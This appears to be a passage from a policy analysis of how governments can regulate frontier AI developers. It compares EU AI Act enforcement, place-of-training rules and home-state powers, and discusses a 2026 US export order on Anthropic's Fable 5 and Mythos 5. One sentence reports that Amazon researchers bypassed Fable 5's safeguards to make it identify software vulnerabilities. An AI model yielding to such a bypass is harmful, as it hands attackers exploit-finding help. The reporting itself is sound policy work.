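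Two features of the data limit this conclusion. The AI Act's duties for models applied during only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. The researchers also relied on public sources, often the companies' own explanations. A company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame a regulator, so the figure of 56 may be too high.

Delays became rarer, and GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 among publicly released models. Developers offered some other models only to selected organisations. In June, Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable because of a US order, not a choice by the company.

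### Refusing the Code of Practice

Meta's dispute over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models did concern the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more predictable enforcement. On 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the company wouldn't sign. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes his complaint that the code created legal uncertainties for developers. Kaplan also thought it went far beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe.

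Meta was still subject to the Act after refusing to sign, and it stayed in the market. It later signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's list of signatories.

Meta's licensing also became more open. On 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that excludes no territory. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's deployment geography as global.

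Meta dropped the Llama exclusions in August 2026, which would have been an odd time to do so if the AI Act had been the reason for them. Muse Glimmer is a weak test, though, because a small open-source model may qualify for the Act's lighter duties. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. That model's licence will show more clearly whether Meta is willing to supply Europeans under the Act.

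### Downloaded weights and foreign connections

Excluding a territory works poorly once a model's weights are public. Durner records in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the download pages on Hugging Face carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. Such a block can stop a download from a German internet address, but a user can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country, or by copying the files from someone who already has them.

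That leaves only the licence to keep people in the EU from using the model. A Munich company with investors and lawyers won't build its product on a model it has no right to use. Hobbyists have to guess what the licence allows. In a user forum post titled *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asks whether someone living in the EU may publish videos made with Tencent's model or should avoid it altogether. A criminal who wants to attack a German hospital will ignore the licence, and can also run the model from outside the Union. Exclusion thus deters the users who pose the least danger. If exclusion also takes the developer outside the AI Act, the developer no longer has to assess for the EU what more dangerous users might do.

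A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can exclude people more effectively than one that releases them. It can check internet addresses, phone numbers and bank cards, and close accounts that it finds belong to Europeans. An engineer in Hamburg with a VPN and a Swiss bank card might still get through. A large German company would find it much harder to evade these checks, because it needs a contract, invoices and technical support. Companies like this usually bring in more money than individuals, so the developer gives up most of its European revenue even if some Europeans continue to use the model.

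### Who pays when a market loses a model?

The developer loses the margin it would have earned in that market. In the example, the large business loses $392 million and the small one loses nothing, because it would have lost money by entering. The loss to customers depends on the alternatives. If the Munich firm's contract-review tool would earn $1 million a year with the excluded model and $900,000 with the next best one, the firm loses $100,000 a year. If no other model could do the job, it loses the full $1 million a year.

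So far, Europeans have usually had close alternatives. GovAI found one period in which the EU lacked the model then ranked as the most capable, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. European software developers could still use the model through its programming interface from the first day. The same delay would do more harm if one model were far ahead of the others, for example at finding security flaws that attackers elsewhere could already exploit.

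The terms of the exclusion also affect who is harmed. Under Meta's clause, European consumers lose little, because they can still use foreign products built on the models, but European software firms have to compete against those products without access to the same models. Under Tencent's clause, consumers lose those products too. The European companies Ericsson and Spotify joined Meta in an open letter criticising the EU's "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, asks policymakers to count delayed access as a drawback when they design rules.

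Delaying a model can also protect people. While Meta's training was on hold, the Irish regulator obtained an easier objection form, longer notice, and filters on the training data and the model's output. The delay helped Facebook users who didn't want their posts in a language model, but it also left European firms without the models they wanted to build on.

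## Can the rules be enforced against a foreign developer?

A developer that stays out of the EU market avoids the AI Act but gives up its European sales. It might instead keep selling there and ignore the rules. Whether it can do so depends on what the European Commission can do to a company whose staff, computers and money are elsewhere.

The Commission's main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and the formal powers as a fallback if those dialogues aren't enough.

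### Requests, tests and orders

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

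The AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out what the Commission can demand for these tests, including the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the testers are trying. But all of this depends on the provider's cooperation, because officials can log in to the Singapore company's server in the Emirates only if the company gives them an account.

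Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, where withdrawal means stopping further supply and recall means getting back or disabling what customers already have. For a model that customers use through a programming interface, both mean closing European accounts.

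These steps take time, so the implementing regulation adds a faster one. If a case is urgent and there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A company could challenge this power because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and an order that keeps a model off the market is arguably neither. The Commission would answer that a procedure for punishing infringements is of little use if the damage happens first. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying such an order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the underlying infringement.

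Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also sees a practical limit. He told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if that is higher, depends on the provider's turnover in the previous financial year:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
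|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is relative to its turnover. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate, so it wouldn't automatically fine a small company the maximum.

The Commission can fine a company only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the infringement to impose the fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

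### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm acts as representative for model providers.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The Commission left out others because it had been in close contact with them for months. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered informal questions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement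 day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 training summaries in early August and estimated that 20 more models should have had one.

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients of the EU information requests are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a company with no European office has answered.

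On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December, it had announced no fine or recall under these powers, but it was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their test incidents.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. That is about one for each company that received a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency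 requirements* (2026), the Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. If an engineer in Singapore used the channel to report a missing risk assessment, that could save the Office months of correspondence.

### Collecting the money

Inside the Union, the Commission can collect a fine without suing the company first. Under *Article 299* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, its decisions imposing a payment are enforceable. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the creditor's usual remedies in that country then apply, such as seizing a bank account. What the Commission can seize depends on the developer:

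| Developer's position | What the Commission can reach |
|---|---|
| Offices or bank accounts in the Union | Those assets, and the company's European sales |
| No office, but paying customers in the Union | Money the customers owe, and future sales |
| Free weights published from abroad | Probably nothing that belongs to the company |

If the Commission fines an American parent company, the money in its German subsidiary's bank account isn't automatically available to pay the fine, because the subsidiary is a separate company. But the parent's assets include its shares in the subsidiary.

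A developer with offices in the Union may still not pay a fine quickly. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many American technology companies, has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law requires a court to confirm these fines before they become payable, and companies contest them. AI Act fines don't need this confirmation, and challenging them in the EU's courts doesn't suspend the duty to pay unless the court orders it. In competition cases, though, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the judgment.

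For a company with customers but no office in the Union, the size of its European business matters most. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €100 million earns €15 million a year in the Union and receives the maximum fine. The Commission could ask national courts to order its customers to pay their invoices to the Commission instead, but collecting the fine this way would take a full year of its European sales. The developer might prefer to leave and never pay. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that earns €4 billion a year in the Union would owe about eight weeks of European sales. It would probably pay, since leaving would cost more.

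If the company leaves, the Commission has little chance of collecting abroad. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's taxes and penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." California and New York have adopted a uniform statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties, so the Commission couldn't expect a court in San Francisco to order payment of an unpaid fine. Singapore's courts, which inherited the English common law, start from the same rule.

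### What can the AI Office make a representative do?

The AI Office can address the authorised representative of a provider outside the Union in addition to the provider or instead of it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must answer requests for documents and cooperate in any action the Office takes on the model.

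The representative can hand over only what it has. A law firm in Vienna that represents the Singapore company can supply the technical file, but it can't give the Office access to weights on a server in the Emirates. Article 101 provides for fines on providers and doesn't mention representatives, so the Office can't make the law firm pay instead. If the company breaks the rules, the firm must resign and explain why. This helps the Office start a case, but the resignation leaves the Office without a local contact and puts the company in breach of Article 54 too.

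It is hard to tell from public sources whether Chinese developers have appointed representatives under the Act. The representative must show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but Article 54 doesn't require anyone to publish it. A representative named in a company's privacy policy may have been appointed only under data protection law, which has a separate requirement.

Some Chinese developers may not need an authorised representative in the EU. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the open-source exemption could apply. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. A Chinese developer that keeps its weights private and sells access to Europeans would need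 a representative for a new model.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Data protection law has a longer record of enforcement against companies abroad. European regulators have so far had their worst result with Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* reports that Clearview has refused to pay except in limited cases, citing its lack of a European base.

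The decisions don't seem to have slowed Clearview down. When the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, the company advertised more than 50 billion photographs, according to Fortune (2024). A year later it claimed more than 60 billion.

In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. noyb points out that prosecutors can then pursue Clearview's managers personally, which could matter if they travel to Europe. In the United Kingdom, the regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022, and the two have disputed since then whether UK law applies. A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. Clearview's appeal reached the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview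 AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Clearview AI is evidently more worried about losing the photographs than about the fine. It argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

Clearview is a poor guide to how the AI Act will work against most of the developers it covers, because they have European business to lose. Clearview said in 2021 that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. Regulators could apply the law because Clearview used Europeans' photographs, but they had no sales to stop. They would face the same problem with a developer that has already left Europe or earns nothing there, for example because it releases its model weights for free.

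### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek had European users. In January 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

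The Garante did not need the companies to have assets in Italy to get this result, but the result was only partial. An Italian firm could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, or rent the model from Microsoft or Amazon, which added it to their cloud services the same week. The Garante was concerned with personal data going to the two Chinese companies, not with the model itself.

DeepSeek later dealt with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had opened a case over whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. DeepSeek had earlier denied being subject to European law, but by then it was negotiating under Italian consumer law. The block may have changed the company's position, or DeepSeek may have agreed just because better warnings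 were easy to provide.

### Reaching the companies in between

In June 2025, after DeepSeek failed to withdraw its apps from Germany as requested, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported them to Apple and Google as illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that host other people's content to review such reports, but it leaves the decision on whether to remove the apps to Apple and Google.

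The Commission is doing something similar with AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. When the EU's ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission has no direct power over intermediaries when it enforces the rules on models, because Articles 91 to 93 concern providers, and a cloud company or repository that only hosts someone else's model isn't a provider. But if the same company offers both the model and a chatbot built on it, the AI Office also supervises the chatbot, with the powers of a market surveillance authority. Under the EU's product rules, such an authority can have a website's content removed or access to it restricted if there is a serious risk and no other measure would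 work. So the Office may find it easier to block the Singapore company's app than its programming interface.

A cloud company in Frankfurt may cooperate without an order if the Commission tells it that a model on its servers breaks EU law, because it has a European business to protect and little reason to defend another firm's product.

Business customers can apply pressure too. The Munich firm that builds its contract-review tool on the Singapore company's model needs documentation from that company. If it doesn't get it, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The firm's clients, such as banks and insurers, will ask whether the model is legal. Once the Commission publicly finds an infringement, they may well insist on another supplier, and the Singapore company would then lose sales whether or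 not it pays the fine.

None of these measures can recover weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose the Singapore company publishes its model and 5,000 people download it before the Commission orders a recall. The company can delete its own upload, and a repository can remove the copies it hosts, but neither can find or disable the 5,000 private copies. Anyone who has one can upload the model again under a new name. If the licence is irrevocable, as many open-source licences are, the developer can't withdraw their permission to use the model either. For open weights, then, the Commission's most useful power is the disputed power to keep a model off the market before release, which it can use only if it knows that a dangerous release is coming.

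### Penalties in California and New York

The state laws carry much smaller penalties. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The RAISE Act's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in under half an hour, so the penalty for a single missing report is trivial. Such a company probably worries more about bad publicity or a wider lawsuit under general state law, like California's against OpenAI.

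Neither statute lets the state order a model off the market. If a foreign developer refuses to pay, the attorney general can win a judgment and collect from the company's American bank accounts or from money its American customers owe it. If the company has no such assets, the state faces the same problem abroad as the Commission, because a court in Hangzhou or Singapore has no duty to collect California's penalties. Even a company in Texas could try to avoid paying, because the rule that states must honour each other's money judgments has an old exception for penalties.

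### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government treats European enforcement against American companies as a trade dispute. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That spring, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In September, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, a trade statute that allows retaliatory tariffs.

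In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions or fees if the EU kept up its approach. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

The threats haven't stopped enforcement altogether. The Commission fined Google despite the February memorandum, and fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA in December. But those cases concerned other laws, and under the AI Act the Commission "may" evaluate a model, request a measure or impose a fine, but doesn't have to. To avoid a tariff, it could extend the informal dialogue for another six months without breaking any rule. The Singapore company can't count on tariff threats to protect it, because Washington has little reason to make them on its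 behalf.

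## Is market access a stronger basis for regulation than the place of training?

Once the Singapore company sells its model in Germany, the European Commission can fine it or make it close its European customers' accounts. The Emirates, where the company trained the model, could have sent officials into the data centre to switch off the chips. Supporters of market-based rules think the Commission is in the better position, because the company can train in another country but can't replace the German market.

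### Why regulate sales?

Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer can move a training run more cheaply than it can replace its customers.
2. Access to a large market is worth more to a developer than the cost of complying with the rules there.
3. Many governments have a market for AI models, while few host the training of the most advanced ones.

The running example supports the first premise. The company's pre-training run costs about $108 million. If the Emirates introduced a strict licence and a data centre in Texas offered the same chips for 10% more, the company could avoid the licence by paying about $11 million extra to train there. Avoiding the EU's rules would mean giving up customers who bring in a margin of $500 million a year. The Commission can therefore demand much more than the Emirates before the company leaves.

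Market access has less of an advantage over place of training when a developer has spent billions on its own data centre, because it can't move the building. When chips are scarce, the developer may also be unable to find 25,000 available elsewhere.

The second premise is true only of large markets, which weakens the third. Under the costs assumed earlier, the company needs a first-year margin of about $56.5 million to break even on entering a market with rules like the EU's. If a country where it earns $20 million copied those rules, the company would do better to leave. So although almost every government has a market, only a few have one large enough for them to impose demanding conditions on their own.

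*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Small markets may not fully explain why so few provisions are binding, because governments also choose non-binding rules to attract investment.

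Even in a large market, regulators may achieve less than they hoped. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to customers in the market with strict rules. They also report the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice concern the model itself, which is costly to vary by market.

### Why regulate training?

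The case for place-of-training rules is mainly about timing, and it also has three premises:

1. The host government can find out about a large training run and stop it before the model exists.
2. Nobody can steal, publish or misuse a model that was never finished.
3. Some dangerous models will never be sold, so a rule about sales may never apply to them.

A training run of this size is hard to hide from the host government, because the data centre's owner knows who rented the chips, how many and for how long. An official who knew that a run used 25,000 chips for ninety days could estimate the training compute to within a factor of about two without asking the developer, whereas the Commission and California mostly depend on the developer's own figure. The owner's records don't show what the chips were computing, though, so the host government would still need a rule requiring customers to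 declare large training runs.

The company could resume a stopped run in another country. Suppose the Emirates orders it to stop on day 45. The company will have saved copies of the half-trained model, and a copy with everything needed to resume training might take up six terabytes, which a fast connection could send to Texas in under two hours. Unless the Emirati police seize the disks first, or Texas also refuses to host the run, the company loses some time and money but keeps its model.

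The second premise is hard to dispute, and it matters most for open weights, which no regulator can recall. The third premise is strongest for models that a developer tests or uses only inside the company, which is also where EU law is weakest. But the host country loses its advantage when the training run ends. If the company copies the finished weights to a server in Singapore and uses the model there, the Emirates has no more control over it than Germany has.

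### The developer's home state

The government of the country where a developer is established has a third kind of power. Even if the company had no data centre or customers in Singapore, the government there could forbid it to train the model in the Emirates, Texas or anywhere else. It could also demand the company's records, restrict who gets access to the finished model and prosecute the directors if they refused.

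People often confuse the home state's power over a developer with the host's power over training, partly because many American developers also train in the United States. The Emirates could have refused to let the Singapore company's run start, even though no frontier developer has its headquarters there. This is a counterexample to Schwab and colleagues, who select jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters and infer that these governments can't regulate a model at the point of its creation. The two powers can also belong to different governments inside one country. When a San Francisco developer trains in Austin, Texas is the host and California is the home state.

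A developer can escape its home state's rules by moving, but this usually costs more than renting chips elsewhere. The company would need a new legal seat, and its senior staff would have to emigrate. If a Singaporean company moved only its legal seat, Singapore could still regulate the people and computers that stayed behind. But a home state's authority covers only its own companies, so Singapore needs a market-based rule to stop a Chinese developer from selling there.

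| | Place of training | Place of establishment | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Before or during the run | At any time | Usually at first supply |
| Can it prevent training? | Yes, but only in the territory | Yes, wherever the company trains | No, though it can make training less profitable |
| Can it prevent internal use? | Only by stopping the run, or if the model stays on machines in the territory | Yes | Usually not; disputed in the EU |
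| Can it prevent use by people in the territory? | Only of models it stopped | Only of its own companies' models | Largely, if the developer keeps the weights |
| What does leaving cost the developer? | New machines and a delay | A new seat, and often new staff | All its sales there |
| Effect on open weights | Can stop them from being created | Can forbid publication, but not recall copies | Can remove public uploads, but not private copies |
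| Which governments can use it? | Those with very large data centres | Those with frontier developers | Any with customers, but only large markets have much leverage |

A government that wants to decide what AI products its residents can buy should regulate sales, because a foreign developer's home state may not share its concerns. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing needs to be the state where the model is trained or the developer's home state, or to persuade a government that is. This comparison rests on the assumption that a developer is free to sell in any market whose conditions it accepts, which was not true for one developer for eighteen days in June 2026.

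### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

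On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including by giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

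Americans were still allowed to use the models, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. and announces the shutdown the same day. The company's other models stayed available. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some organisations, including Dragos and Cisco, also kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos.

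On 26 June, the government let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad, and gave no date.

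European governments could do little about the US export controls on Anthropic except make requests. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Commission held talks with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

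### The EU cybersecurity agency's wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test Mythos 5 because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. ENISA seems to have lost only an offer of access, though some reports list it among the organisations that the order cut off. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how the European side would keep the model secure.

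The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a hundred days after the first reports of the offer. The order was in force for eighteen of those days. It may have delayed access by more than eighteen days, since Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the US government when the controls ended. But the talks about secure access had begun before the order and could have taken weeks without it.

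By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September.

On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to demand access to models for its own tests, and Regnier had said earlier that it would use this power to get Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. This demand would have had a plausible legal basis because Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model, was on sale in Europe. The Commission could therefore argue that Mythos 5 was on the Union market too.

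In September, however, Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission hasn't said whether the threat played a part. OpenAI had given the Commission access to an earlier model before the power existed, so its speed doesn't show whether the power had an effect either.

### What can a market do when the supplier's government says no?

Control over market access lets a government refuse a model or set conditions for selling it, but not obtain a model that the developer can't or won't supply. In June, Anthropic had to take Fable 5 off the European market, although it wanted to sell the model there and the EU had no objection. The Commission's strongest sanction is to remove a model from that market, which is no threat to a company that has already had to withdraw it.

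If the US government issued the same order today, it could also stop the Commission from testing the model. Commission officials are foreign nationals, so Anthropic would need a US licence to give them an account. It would risk a fine under the AI Act if it refused, or prosecution in the United States if it gave them access without a licence. The Commission would probably hesitate to punish a company for obeying its own government. Anthropic would very likely put the American order first, as it did in June.

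The order is evidence for the power of a company's home country, not for place-of-training rules. The US government could act because Anthropic, its managers and its staff were in the United States. It stopped no training run, and it didn't need to know where Anthropic had trained Fable 5. If Anthropic had trained the model in Norway, a Norwegian licensing law would have given Europeans no way to turn it back on.

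It isn't clear that the order was lawful. Lutnick relied on one provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and another that covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown points out that a worldwide ban on these grounds has no precedent, and that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

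Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule that releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rule excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though skilled engineers can turn it back into source code.

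An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Doubts about the order's legality made no difference to Europeans while it lasted, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey before a court rules.

This one case supports only limited conclusions. It lasted less than three weeks, and Europeans had close alternatives. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same software weaknesses that had alarmed the government. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the popular description of the order as a kill switch for Europe.

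The order also hurt the United States, since it took the model away from Americans and harmed an American company, and this may have shortened it. A later order could do less harm to the United States if developers learn to check nationality, because an American developer that can reliably tell Europeans from Americans can cut off only the Europeans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals.

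The US government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order to Anthropic and that no such review was needed. If that is right, one department can issue another such order within a day.

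So the argument for market-based rules needs a fourth premise, that the developer's home state will let it sell. A government can make this safer to assume by having several suppliers from different countries, or at least one at home. Open weights help too. If a Munich firm had already downloaded a model, no foreign government's order to the developer could have switched off the firm's copy, though this also makes open weights hard for a regulator to control.

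### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This market-based rule is worded much like the effects doctrine, so it could apply to a foreign developer with no customers in Korea if its model affects people there. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea.

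Developers must manage the risks of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Singapore company's model was trained with 9.6 × 10^25, so it would narrowly avoid this duty, as it does the duties in California and New York.

The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine may be less than a company would pay a lawyer to read the Act. A smaller market can avoid driving developers away by keeping its penalties low, but compliance then depends on developers' goodwill or their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

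China also regulates services by where the public uses them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked, which doesn't depend on collecting a fine.

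The measures don't cover companies and research institutions that develop or use models without offering a service to the public in China, such as a developer in Hangzhou that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff. Unlike most governments, China could have relied on any of the three bases, since it has frontier developers, large data centres and a huge market. It chose the market for these rules because they are largely about what the Chinese public reads and sees, and for that purpose it matters little where a model was trained.

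### The bills before Congress

The United States can also use all three bases, and the bills before Congress mix them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, members have put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Release is a market trigger, so a developer that didn't release its model wouldn't need approval. The requirement would still go further than anything in the AI Act. It would give foreign governments an interest in American decisions, because a model that an American developer isn't allowed to release at home is unlikely to be released in Germany.

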